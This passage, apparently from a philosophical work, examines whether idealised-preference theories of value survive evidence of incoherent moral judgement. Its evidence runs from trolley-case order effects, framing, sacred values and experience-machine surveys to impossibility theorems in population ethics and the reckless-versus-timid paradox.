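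The order of the cases also seemed to affect which general principles the philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing it as a side effect, which makes Push worse than Switch. Of the philosophers who read Switch first, 62% accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. They may have chosen a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

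The follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), did not reproduce that result. The order of the cases had almost no effect on whether philosophers accepted the doctrine, but it still had a large effect on verdicts about the cases. The participants were 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. Among those who read Switch before Push, 24% rated the two acts alike, compared with 45% of those who read Push first.

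Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed this experiment to find people whom the order of the cases would not affect. They told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants typically spent 98 seconds on their first trolley case instead of 49. They were also less likely to rate the two acts alike (39% rather than 54%), so reflection did change their views, but the order affected them just as much. Philosophers who already knew the problem, claimed expertise on it or said they had a stable opinion about it were no less affected. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave equal ratings in one order and 56% in the other, although there were only 99 of them.

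### Saved or dead

The same participants answered questions adapted from an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In one question, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. Programme A saves 200 of them for certain. Programme B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die. The percentages below are for the first such question each person saw, which was about either the disease or a nuclear accident.

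| | Chose the gamble when the question said "saved" | Chose the gamble when it said "die" |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 32% | 79% |
| Other academics | 43% | 83% |

Because the philosophers were randomly assigned a wording, the wording must have determined the answers of at least roughly 47% of them. David Mandel has suggested that this could be rational. Someone might read "200 people will be saved" as at least 200, which makes the certain option look better, and "600 people will die" as at least 600, which makes it look worse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the effect should then have been smaller among experts, who know that the numbers are meant to be exact.

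In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann describe a later, preregistered test of five such effects. The wording influenced both moral philosophers and laypeople, with no statistically significant difference between the groups overall. Philosophers did better on one story, in which a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned the five he would save or the one he would kill, but philosophers showed no significant effect. Horvath and Wiegmann think this offers little reassurance, because nobody can tell which effects philosophers will resist without testing them.

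### What a minute's reflection can show

Training, familiarity with the arguments and time to think are about the closest thing we have to partial idealisation. These experiments did not find that philosophers were less sensitive to the order of presentation than other people, so a defender of idealised-preference accounts can't use them to argue that further idealisation would remove order effects.

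The way the verdicts changed is also awkward for idealised-preference accounts. Someone who condemns Push and then judges Switch more harshly is presumably trying to treat like cases alike, as a careful reasoner should. But this leads her to a view of Switch that she might not have reached if she had considered Switch first. More reflection of the same kind would not obviously remove this path dependence.

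The defender can fairly answer that a minute and a half is not long reflection. Nobody showed the participants how they would have answered if the questions had come in the other order, then asked them to settle on one view. Perhaps most would have agreed on the same view. The philosopher Regina Rini has suggested that some respondents had never made up their minds about these cases, and so had no answer to remember. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their results surprising, and still doubt that question order would sway someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem.

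Judgements of Push were more stable than judgements of Switch. On a scale where 7 is extremely bad, the average rating of Push was 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, while the rating of Switch rose from 3.2 to 4.2. From these data alone, an advisor could say with some confidence that most people object to the push, but she would be much less sure what they think of the switch.

Horvath and Wiegmann remark that if intuitions reveal our moral commitments, such biases will often hide those commitments from us, which assumes that we have them. Tinbergen's gull chicks turned out to have a fairly definite preference once the experimenters showed them every model equally often. It is harder to say what the equivalent would be for Switch, since anyone who reads both cases has to read one first.

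### Trade-offs people refuse to consider

In the trolley problem, people agree to compare the two outcomes. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied comparisons that people reject. They call a value *sacred* if a moral community treats it as infinitely or transcendently important, so that nobody may weigh it against ordinary goods such as money. Most Americans will put a price on a house or a gardener's services but not on a baby, a vote or a human organ. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a summary of a later chapter by Tetlock, reports that 90% oppose markets in organs and in adoption.

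In the experiments, people responded to proposals of this kind with moral outrage. They also reaffirmed the values that the proposal had threatened, which the researchers call moral cleansing. The theory behind the experiments predicts that merely considering such a trade will make someone feel tainted, and that observers will think worse of a decision-maker the longer he considers it, even if he refuses. On this view, which Tetlock and colleagues summarise as "to compare is to destroy", someone who works out what she would accept in exchange for her child has already failed as a parent.

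Refusing to trade a sacred value for money can be coherent. A person could rank outcomes by the sacred value first and consider money only to break ties, and that ranking would contain no cycles. But few people live by it. A father who says that nothing could compensate for a risk to his daughter's life will still drive her to the cinema. Tetlock and colleagues note that a community may declare a value infinite while its members make choices that don't treat it that way.

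Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as a routine one or as a tragic one, meaning a conflict between two sacred values. For example, many people would be outraged if a hospital declined to pay for a child's operation in order to save a million dollars. If the hospital explained that the same money would keep a ward open for other sick children, many of them would probably see the choice as painful but legitimate.

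Whether this counts against idealisation depends on what the new description adds. If the money will keep the ward open, people have learned something relevant, and an ideal advisor would have known it from the start. If the hospital would have spent it on offices, the new description only misleads them. Idealisation is harder to defend when both descriptions are accurate and complete and people still respond differently. Tetlock calls the reframing rhetorical, which suggests that at least some of his cases are of this kind.

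Sacred values also create a problem for idealisation, because the idealised advisor has to compare all the options, and the person being advised may think such comparisons disloyal. Railton's version partly solves this by asking what the idealised person would want the actual person to want. The advisor could then compare the options and recommend that she never do so herself. She might still object to taking advice from someone who had weighed her children against other goods.

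### A war with room for compromise

The strongest evidence that moral judgements are coherent comes from a dilemma that allows compromise. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 American adults how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. The country can fight on with conventional weapons, which will kill many soldiers on both sides. It can bomb the enemy's cities, which will kill civilians but end the war sooner. It can also do some of each. In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if there is no bombing, and nearly all of them will live if the bombing kills 4 million civilians.

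Each participant judged 21 of these scenarios, in which each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. They then judged all 21 again with a change in who had been willing to fight. In the basic version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other versions, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

Guzmán and colleagues checked the answers for consistency using a test from economics, the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*. When a person chooses X from a menu, she reveals that she considers X at least as good as everything else on it. The test also assumes that she would always rather save more people if nobody else dies as a result. Her choices violate the axiom if they reveal, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she considers X at least as good as Y, but one of them also reveals that she considers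 Y strictly better.

Two of the menus from the experiment show how somebody could fail. Each pair gives civilians spared and then soldiers saved, in millions.

| | Options | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| War 1 | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) | (2, 0) |
| War 2 | (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 4) | (1, 2) |

In War 1 she chooses (2, 0) when she could have had (1, 3). But (1, 3) is better than (1, 2), since it saves a million more soldiers and spares just as many civilians. So her choice implies

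(2, 0) ≻ (1, 2).

In War 2 she chooses (1, 2) when she could have had (2, 1), which is better than (2, 0) for the same sort of reason. So this choice implies

(1, 2) ≻ (2, 0).

No ranking of the outcomes allows both. A person could commit up to 152 such violations over 21 scenarios, because each new choice can clash with any earlier one. The results for the basic version were as follows.

| | No violations | Seven or fewer |
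|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% |
| Participants who chose any compromise | 59% | 92% |
| Simulated people who are consistent apart from one random slip | 39% | 76% |
| Simulated people who answer at random | about 0% | 1% |

In the other two versions, 77% or 78% of participants had no violations. The figures for all participants slightly overstate consistency, because anyone who spared the civilians all 21 times, or sacrificed them all 21 times, could not have a violation. About 31% did one or the other in the basic version. The second row is stronger evidence of consistency, because the people in it had many chances to contradict themselves and still did better than simulated people who made a single mistake.

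Participants also responded sensibly to the story. They sacrificed more civilians when the civilians had supported the war, and fewer when the soldiers had volunteered. Sixty-nine percent of participants never sacrificed more members of a group when it was unwilling than when it was willing. For comparison, Guzmán and colleagues simulated people by drawing each answer at random from participants' answers to the same scenario in the same version of the story. On average, the simulated answers shifted with the story just as much, but fewer than 1% of the simulated people never sacrificed more members of a group when it was unwilling.

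Guzmán and colleagues infer that the mind has an unconscious system that weighs conflicting moral values. They contrast this with Joshua Greene's theory that an emotional alarm rules out harming bystanders and allows no trade-offs. If that were so, compromises should be rare and haphazard, but 71% of people chose some. Greene disputed the study, and Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that no version of his theory can explain such consistent compromises. An idealised-preference account need not take a side, because it requires people's judgements to be coherent, whatever mechanism produces them.

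A more relevant doubt is whether passing the test requires any weighing of values. Suppose someone always picks the midpoint, sparing half the civilians and saving half the soldiers. If the options were continuous, she would never violate the axiom, because the midpoint always maximises civilians spared multiplied by soldiers saved. She would appear to have a subtle moral ranking even if she picked the midpoint out of habit. Some participants may have done this, but the average participant did not, and saved a larger share of the soldiers as the number of soldiers saved per civilian sacrificed rose.

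The test also covers only part of coherence. It checks for cycles in choices that participants made in one sitting, across 21 scenarios that always described the options as deaths. Nobody asked them the same questions a month later, or in terms of lives saved. Guzmán and colleagues think the mind builds a temporary ranking for each situation and then lets it fade. If so, a person could be perfectly consistent within one sitting and build a different ranking the next time, perhaps because of a different wording. Guzmán and colleagues' results and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's can therefore both be right.

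### How much the forced choice explains

Some apparent incoherence does come from offering people only extremes. Suppose a woman counts each civilian as three soldiers and adds up the lives. If a war puts C civilians and S soldiers at risk, sparing all the civilians scores 3C and saving all the soldiers scores S, so she will favour bombing whenever

S / C > 3.

She refuses to bomb when each civilian death would save two soldiers but agrees when it would save five. A single ranking explains both answers, though an observer might conclude that she follows an absolute rule against killing civilians in the first case and simply counts lives in the second. In the six of the 21 scenarios that allowed only the extremes, more people chose to sacrifice the civilians when more soldiers would be saved per civilian, as this explanation predicts.

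A forced choice can also make people's answers unstable. Someone who would have liked a compromise may find both extremes about equally bad, so a small influence can decide which one she picks. This could explain part of the disease result, because the two programmes save the same number of people on average (a quarter of 800 is 200). If many people are close to indifferent, the wording only breaks a tie, and an advisor could tell them that either programme will do. This is a guess, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not ask how strongly people preferred their answer.

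It doesn't explain the trolley results, though. Those participants rated each act on a seven-point scale, so they could give intermediate answers, and the order still changed their ratings.

### Starting inside the experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the most extreme case of an engineered reward. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and the machine gives you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While inside, you think it is all really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, and took this to show that something matters to us besides how our lives feel.

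Most people do refuse, but they might do so because they prefer whatever life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the starting point. He asked students to imagine that a stranger comes to the door and tells them they have been in such a machine all along, by mistake. They can stay, with no memory of the conversation, or go back to their real life. In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers tested Nozick's original question and a new one, in which a stranger has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Participants say which would be better for the stranger from now on.

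| Study | Story | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | You are outside and may enter | 16% |
| De Brigard | You are inside, and know little about your real life | 46% |
| De Brigard | You are inside, and are really a prisoner | 87% |
| De Brigard | You are inside, and are really a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | A stranger has spent half his life in each | 55% |

Neither what the two lives contain nor a preference for staying put can explain people's choices on its own. The machine is much more popular with those who imagine they are already in it, yet about half still left for an unknown life.

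Disbelief in the scenarios could explain some or all of the gap between 16% and 46%, so the gap is not a reliable measure of status quo bias. Somebody outside the machine may stay out because she worries that it will break down or that the people running it are lying, whatever Nozick stipulates. Somebody who hears from a stranger at the door that her whole life is a simulation may stay where she is because she doesn't believe him.

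Weijers's last story helps separate the two influences. The man has no single status quo, since he has spent half his life in each condition, and participants are told to assume that the machine works perfectly and that his family will be looked after. With both influences reduced, participants were almost evenly divided. But the story also changes the question to what would be best for another person. People may think the machine would be good for him and still refuse it themselves, out of pride or a sense of duty.

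These surveys don't show that any one person has incoherent preferences, because the percentages compare different people, and some people may care more about reality than others. The surveys do show that refusing to plug in is, on its own, weak evidence of what a person values.

An ideal advisor would have no trouble with disbelief, since she would know whether the machine worked. The starting point is harder to deal with. A woman who stays in the machine because she loves the life she has known is not obviously making a mistake, even if she would have loved another life as much. If she would want different things from the two starting points, a theorist has to decide whether her attachment to the familiar is a bias to remove or one of the values he is supposed to respect. (Whether the advisor should have to try the machine herself is a question about informed preference more generally.)

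### Are unusual cases a fair test?

Edouard Machery argues in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017) that we should mostly suspend judgement about cases like these, because our judgement about them is unreliable. Philosophers' cases tend to be unusual, and they often separate features that normally occur together. For example, shoving somebody in front of a vehicle normally does far more harm than good, so in ordinary life we never need to know whether we object to the violence or to the harm. In Push, the act is still violent but saves lives overall.

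A result in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up fits this picture. For some participants, they replaced the push with a lever that drops the victim through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. The victim's death is a means of saving the five in both versions, yet people rated the push worse, at 5.3 on average against 4.5 for the trapdoor. They may really think that laying hands on someone is worse than pulling a lever, or shoving may feel worse only because it usually is worse.

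Defenders of thought experiments reply that separating the features is the purpose of these cases. A physicist who wants to know whether heavy things fall faster removes the air, although almost nothing on Earth falls in a vacuum. Machery's supporters can answer that a stopwatch works as well in a vacuum as anywhere else, but we can't be sure that moral judgement works as well in unusual cases as in ordinary ones. Max Deutsch instead argues in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015) that philosophers support their verdicts about cases with arguments, so the reliability of their immediate reactions matters less than critics suppose.

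Deutsch's reply seems to deserve some weight, but arguments need premises, and a person's premises may themselves depend on which case she met first. Idealised-preference accounts also complicate the charge that a judgement is unreliable, because on such an account a judgement can be wrong only about what the person would think after idealisation. Machery's argument then becomes the claim that our present reactions to strange cases poorly predict our idealised ones. This protects the account from most of the experiments, but it leaves the advisor with only the person's attitudes to ordinary cases, which may fit several verdicts equally well.

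### Conflict without contradiction

The experiments so far raised the worry that people give conflicting answers to the same question. Someone facing a moral dilemma may give the same answer every time and still feel that two of their principles contradict each other. Ruth Barcan Marcus showed in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that the principles in a dilemma need not be contradictory.

Marcus imagines a card game in which two players each turn over a card. Black cards beat red ones, and high cards beat low ones. If one player turns over the ace of hearts and the other the two of spades, each card beats the other and the game is stuck. The rules are still consistent, because the cards could fall so that no such pair ever came up. Marcus calls a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every situation that arises, and inconsistent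 if there is none. Keeping promises and helping the innocent are easily consistent in this sense. The man who promised his dying friend to keep a secret was just unlucky in what the secret turned out to be.

Marcus adds that a single principle is enough to create a dilemma. If identical twins are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, his duty to save lives gives him equal reason to save each. This is hardly a problem for an idealised-preference account, since an advisor can say that he should save one and that it doesn't matter which. Marcus also thinks that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts rarely happen. An advisor could recommend that too, for instance by warning against unconditional promises of secrecy, though this wouldn't help the man who has already made one.

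There is still an argument that he faces a contradiction:

1. He ought to keep the secret.
2. He ought to help the prisoner.
3. So he ought to do both.
4. Whatever he ought to do, he can do.
5. But he can't do both.

Bernard Williams, in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), rejects the step to line 3. The man has each obligation separately, but it doesn't follow that he has a third obligation, to do the impossible. Williams thinks moral conflicts are in this respect more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. Someone who discovers which of two incompatible beliefs is false has no reason to keep it, but someone who can have only one of two things they want may choose without hesitation and still miss the other. Similarly, an obligation that a person rightly overrides can survive as regret.

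So the man might tell the court what he knows, be sure that he was right, and feel for years that he betrayed his friend. He would do the same again, however the question was worded and whichever half of the story he heard first, so his preferences between the two acts are coherent. He feels regret because he had something to lose either way, and it would be a mistake to take that regret as a sign of what he really wanted.

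## Proofs that some judgements about extreme cases conflict

The man who promised to keep his dying friend's secret could, with better luck, have obeyed both of his principles all his life. But if someone's judgements about which worlds are better form a cycle, as the traveller's do, at least one of them is false whatever else she learns, unless "better than" can be cyclic. Such conflicts are hard to notice in extreme cases because each judgement may look obvious on its own, and it may take a long argument to show that they conflict.

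When the order of two trolley cases changes people's verdicts, a defender of idealised preferences can hope that longer reflection would remove the effect. A proof that someone's judgements are inconsistent rules out this defence. The defender then needs a reason to think that reflection would lead that person to give up one particular judgement rather than another.

The best-known proofs are about which populations are better than others, not what is good for one person. They matter most for idealised-preference accounts that cover everything an agent values, such as Carlsmith's idealising subjectivism and CEV.

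### Adding lives worth living

Derek Parfit published the *mere addition* argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Welfare here measures how good a life is for the person living it, and a life that is neither good nor bad has welfare 0. World A contains 1,000 people with excellent lives. A-plus contains the same people, just as well off, and another 1,000 whose lives are modest but worth living. B contains 2,000 people who are all equally well off.

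| World | People and their welfare | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A-plus | 1,000 at 100 and 1,000 at 20 | 120,000 | 60 |
| B | 2,000 at 70 | 140,000 | 70 |

A-plus doesn't seem worse than A, since the extra people have lives worth living and take nothing from anyone. B seems better than A-plus, because its total and average welfare are higher and everyone is equally well off. So B seems better than A, although everyone in A is better off than anyone in B.

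Many people could live with that, but the argument can start again from B. Add 2,000 people at 14, then compare the result with a world C of 4,000 people at 49. Each round doubles the population and multiplies its welfare by 0.7, so after n rounds there are

1,000 × 2ⁿ people, each with welfare 100 × 0.7ⁿ.

After 13 rounds there are 8,192,000 people, each with a welfare of about 0.97, and total welfare is 79 times what it was in A. Their lives are barely worth living, yet by this reasoning their world is better than A. Parfit called this kind of result the *repugnant conclusion*. His own version starts with at least ten billion people who have a very high quality of life.

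Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, identifies four premises that conflict here, and the encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) adds the assumption about comparability:

1. Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make a world worse.
2. If two worlds have the same number of people, and one has both higher average welfare and more equality, that one is better.
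3. "Better than" is transitive, so if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.
4. Any two populations are comparable, meaning that one is better or they are equally good.
5. A world of excellent lives is better than any world, however large, in which lives are barely worth living.

Someone could reject the first premise because she cares about average welfare, which is lower in A-plus than in A. But judging by the average would sometimes require her to prefer adding miserable people to adding people with positive welfare. Suppose a world has a million people at 100, and she must add either a million people at 20 or a thousand people at −50, whose lives are miserable. The first addition lowers the average to 60, and the second lowers it only to about 99.9.

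Rejecting comparability is a more modest change. Perhaps A-plus is neither better than A, worse than A, nor equally good, because there is no exact rate at which more lives make up for lower quality. B could then be better than A-plus without being better than A. This blocks the argument, but if the person is willing to move to any world that is not worse than her present one, she could still go from A to A-plus, then to B, and so on until she reaches the world of eight million people, which she thinks is worse than A.

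### A theorem with weaker premises

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has tried to prove similar conflicts from premises that are harder to reject. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), he showed that any theory that ranks populations by welfare and meets three reasonable conditions has at least one of three counter-intuitive implications. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), he set out five conditions that he considered more compelling than those of earlier theorems, and argued that no ranking satisfies them all.

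| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian dominance | If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better. |
| General non-extreme priority | Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones matters at least as much as slightly raising one other person's welfare. |
| Non-elitism | A slight loss to the best-off person is acceptable if it lifts enough worse-off people to her new level. |
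| Weak non-sadism | For some number of people who suffer badly enough, adding them is never better than adding people with lives worth living, however many. |
| Weak quality addition | Whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones. |

The last condition replaces Parfit's ban on the repugnant conclusion. Someone who gives suffering more weight than happiness might accept the repugnant conclusion and still hold this condition. Total utilitarians, who rank populations by the sum of welfare, must reject the condition, because on their view enough barely good lives make up for any amount of agony. Arrhenius calls this implication the *very repugnant conclusion*.

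The proof compares five worlds. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are the three lowest levels at which life is worth living.

| World | Who lives in it |
|---|---|
| P | A vast crowd, partly at level 1 and partly at level 2 |
| Q | Some people with excellent lives and a vast crowd at level 1 |
| R | The same excellent lives and some terrible ones |
| S | Fewer excellent lives, and some people at level 3 |
| T | A vast crowd, the same size as in P, all at level 3 |

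Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as good as Y". With suitable numbers of people, the conditions imply

P ≽ Q ≽ R ≽ S ≽ T ≻ P.

P is at least as good as Q by non-elitism, because going from Q to P lowers the excellent lives to level 2 but raises a far larger number of people to it from level 1. Q is at least as good as R by weak non-sadism. R is at least as good as S by the priority condition, because going from R to S would raise the terrible lives to level 3 only by lowering many excellent ones to the same level. Arrhenius derives from the quality and priority conditions together that the excellent lives in S count for at least as much as the crowd in T, so S is at least as good as T. T is better than P by egalitarian dominance. But if "at least as good as" is transitive, the first four comparisons imply that P is at least as good as T, which contradicts the fifth.

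In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas gives a much shorter version of the proofs and corrects an apparent problem with this theorem, the sixth in Arrhenius's series.

A sceptical reader might doubt the step from R to S most. The priority condition concerns a slight gain to one person, and it seems right that such a gain is not worth turning many excellent lives into barely good ones. But applied repeatedly, as in the proof, the condition implies that people should be left in misery so that enough others can have excellent lives. Many people would reject that implication, and would then have to reject the condition too or deny that a finite number of slight improvements leads from misery to a life worth living. Arrhenius thinks the second option is hopeless, since the improvements can be as small as one likes.

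Incomparability helps less here than it did with mere addition, because Arrhenius does not assume that every pair of populations is comparable. Someone who wants to use incomparability to avoid the conflict therefore has to deny one of the five conditions. Arrhenius also points out that the conflict would remain even if we had all the information we could want about people's welfare.

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested that "better than" might not be transitive. Someone who agreed could keep all five conditions without contradiction. But Arrhenius argues that a version of the theorem about what people ought to choose can be proved without assuming transitivity. In that version, the conditions imply that every available act is wrong in some possible situation. These rules could still be consistent by Marcus's test, since people could obey them all in a world where nobody ever faced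 that situation. A ranking of populations can't be defended this way, because it compares P with T whether or not anyone has to choose between them.

Dropping transitivity is an especially awkward solution for an idealised-preference account. One reason to idealise preferences was to remove cycles like the traveller's, but on this solution the idealised person would deliberately keep such a cycle.

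### Trading a certain year for a vast chance

A similar conflict arises over the good of a single person. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on her deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. She accepts, and he then offers ten times as many years for another tiny cut in the probability. After 50,000 such trades, her ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and she dies that night.

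The chain is much shorter if she will accept a 10% cut in the probability each time.

| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 100 | 81% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 35% |
| 44 | 10⁴⁴ | 1% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 1 in 38,000 |

The expected number of years after n trades is 10ⁿ × 0.9ⁿ = 9ⁿ, so anyone who maximises expected years will accept every offer. Beckstead and Thomas's argument also applies to people who value gambles in other ways. If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. Someone who accepts this is *reckless*, because she thinks that for any certain benefit and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize would make the gamble better. If she instead refuses somewhere along the chain, however small the cuts in probability,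 she is *timid*, because at that point she thinks no increase in the prize, however large, would make up for a tiny loss of probability. If she is neither reckless nor timid, she has to give up transitivity.

Timidity seems natural for length of life, at least at first. A woman might think that ten billion happy years are about as good as a life could get. Beckstead and Thomas ask what she should then think of two bets on a coin. Both pay a long happy life on heads and misery on tails:

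| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Second bet | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If the extra years she would get on heads are worth almost nothing to her, the extra second of misery can outweigh them, and she should take the first bet. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausibly cautious. Someone who doubts that a person could have any use for 10⁸⁰ years may not be troubled by it.

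Timidity is harder to accept when the gambles are over other people's lives. Suppose a timid person thinks that a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number. We can change the first gamble so that it saves 10,000 people in 99 of every 100 winning cases and 999 people in the other. This is surely an improvement, and so is each further change that multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 improvements in all, the gamble offers a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. By transitivity, it is better than the original gamble, so her judgement was wrong.

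If value has an upper limit, the importance of helping people can also depend on events that have nothing to do with them. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would matter very little if enough wonderful things had already happened in remote galaxies.

Recklessness conflicts with other principles that are at least as attractive. In the St Petersburg gamble, a person tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ units of value if that takes n tosses. Its expected value is

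½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. Someone who goes by expected value would therefore swap her winnings, whatever they were, for a fresh gamble of the same kind. Yet the fresh gamble is no better than the one she has just played. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless person faces a gamble like this, even if she doesn't calculate expected values, unless she denies that a prospect is at least as good as another when it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

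They also argue that a reckless person will prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit, however certain. They imagine descendants of ours who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that an infinite benefit is impossible. These people could build a superb finite utopia. If they were reckless, they would probably put nearly all their resources into researching infinite benefits instead, and continue even as the chance of success shrank.

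A thoughtful person might want to avoid choosing, and give some credence to a reckless theory and some to a timid one. Suppose each theory has a utility function uᵢ, a numerical measure of how good outcomes are, and she treats uncertainty between theories as expected utility theory treats any other risk. If she also prefers whatever at least one of the theories favours and none opposes, her own utility function must be a weighted sum,

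u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

with every weight αᵢ above zero. A reckless theory's utility has no upper limit, so the sum has none, and she is reckless too, however little she believes the theory. She could avoid this by following only the theory she finds most likely. But then someone designing an idealisation procedure has to decide how the ideal advisor should handle her own doubts, and this decision alone could determine whether she tells the dying woman to keep trading.

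Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity, but they think it reasonable to become more confident that it fails, because their argument raises new problems for the other options and none for rejecting transitivity.

### How far to trust the sense of repugnance

The simplest reply to Parfit's argument is to accept its conclusion, and this has become more respectable over time. In a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. In their view, the fact that the conclusion follows from many plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They add that other features of a theory matter and may be decisive. They take no position on whether the conclusion is true, and the statement records only their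 views, not those of the whole field.

The signatories disagree about the reasons. Some distrust the intuition because nobody can really picture such large numbers, and because people are bad at adding up many small amounts. When we imagine the two worlds, we may picture ourselves living in them and prefer the one where we would be better off. We may also hear "barely worth living" and think of a life that is bad. Others doubt that we can say which lives are barely worth living before we have decided how to rank populations.

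Distrust of large numbers gives idealised-preference accounts a reason to prefer one repair, which the traveller with three cities lacked. The judgement that A is better than a world of eight million poor lives depends on a comparison we can hardly imagine, whereas we can judge the step from A to A-plus with a few people in mind. Railton's ideal advisor has unlimited powers of imagination, so she could consider eight million lives as vividly as eight. We can't test which world she would prefer. If she found the larger world better, the conflict would disappear. But she might still prefer A, and then we could no longer attribute that preference to a failure of imagination.

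The joint statement helps less with Arrhenius's theorem, which doesn't assume that the repugnant conclusion is false. Someone who accepts that conclusion must still give up one of the five conditions. Total utilitarians give up weak quality addition and accept the very repugnant conclusion too. Distrust of our intuitions about large numbers may make that conclusion easier to accept, but misery is not hard to imagine, and the idea that enough dull lives could make up for any amount of it seems troubling for reasons besides the number of lives involved.

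Another response is to ask whether the conflict matters in practice. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, defend deflationary replies to both the practical and the theoretical challenge. Zuber and colleagues note that theories which disagree about the repugnant conclusion may agree in every case that people could face. This is more reassuring for policy than for an account of what makes things valuable, since on Carlsmith's definition only the idealised person's attitudes to the remote cases can make an answer about them true.

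### What a reflective person would give up

None of these proofs shows that an idealised person would be incoherent. A total utilitarian ranks finite populations by the sum of their welfare, which produces no cycles, and a woman who puts a firm upper limit on the value of extra years can rank all the devil's tickets. Reflection can restore consistency in either case. As with the traveller's cities, however, the proof does not settle which judgement to give up.

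A sensible person would probably give up whichever judgement she held least firmly. This may work well if her judgements differ clearly in strength and their order stays the same as she reflects. But if their strength depends on which case she considered first, as the trolley experiments suggest it sometimes does, two equally careful processes of reflection could lead her to give up different judgements.

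The philosophers who work on these problems provide some evidence of what idealisation would do to people's views. They know the proofs and have had years to think, so they are much closer to idealised judges than people who spend a minute and a half on a trolley case. Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that we should accept the repugnant conclusion. Temkin is willing to question transitivity, while Arrhenius keeps it and doubts that any satisfactory theory exists. Their disagreement is a problem for CEV, which acts only where people's idealised wishes agree. It is less of a problem for accounts that make value relative to each person, because Tännsjö and Temkin may have started with different convictions and could each have reached the right answer for himself.

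Parfit's change of mind is harder to explain that way. Late in his career he called his earlier reasoning about the repugnant conclusion a "mistake", because "we cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible". He may never have accepted the conclusion, but he came to give its apparent implausibility much less weight. Perhaps he corrected an error that any version of him would eventually have found. But another thirty years might have changed his mind again, so a theorist who asks what Parfit would think after long reflection has to specify how long the reflection lasts.

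Values that conflict in these ways can still be coherent to a considerable degree. Reckless and timid advisors could both tell the dying woman to exchange one certain year of life for a 99.9% chance of ten, and her own attitudes probably favour the exchange too. But her attitudes may not determine when she should stop making such exchanges.

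## Thought experiments about addiction and informed preference

The dying woman who trades tickets with the devil holds all her conflicting judgements at once. Someone who becomes addicted to a drug may instead hold one view before she tries it, another while she craves it and a third after she recovers, and each view may be internally consistent. Philosophers often use addiction to test theories of desire, because an addicted person can badly want something that she wishes she did not want.

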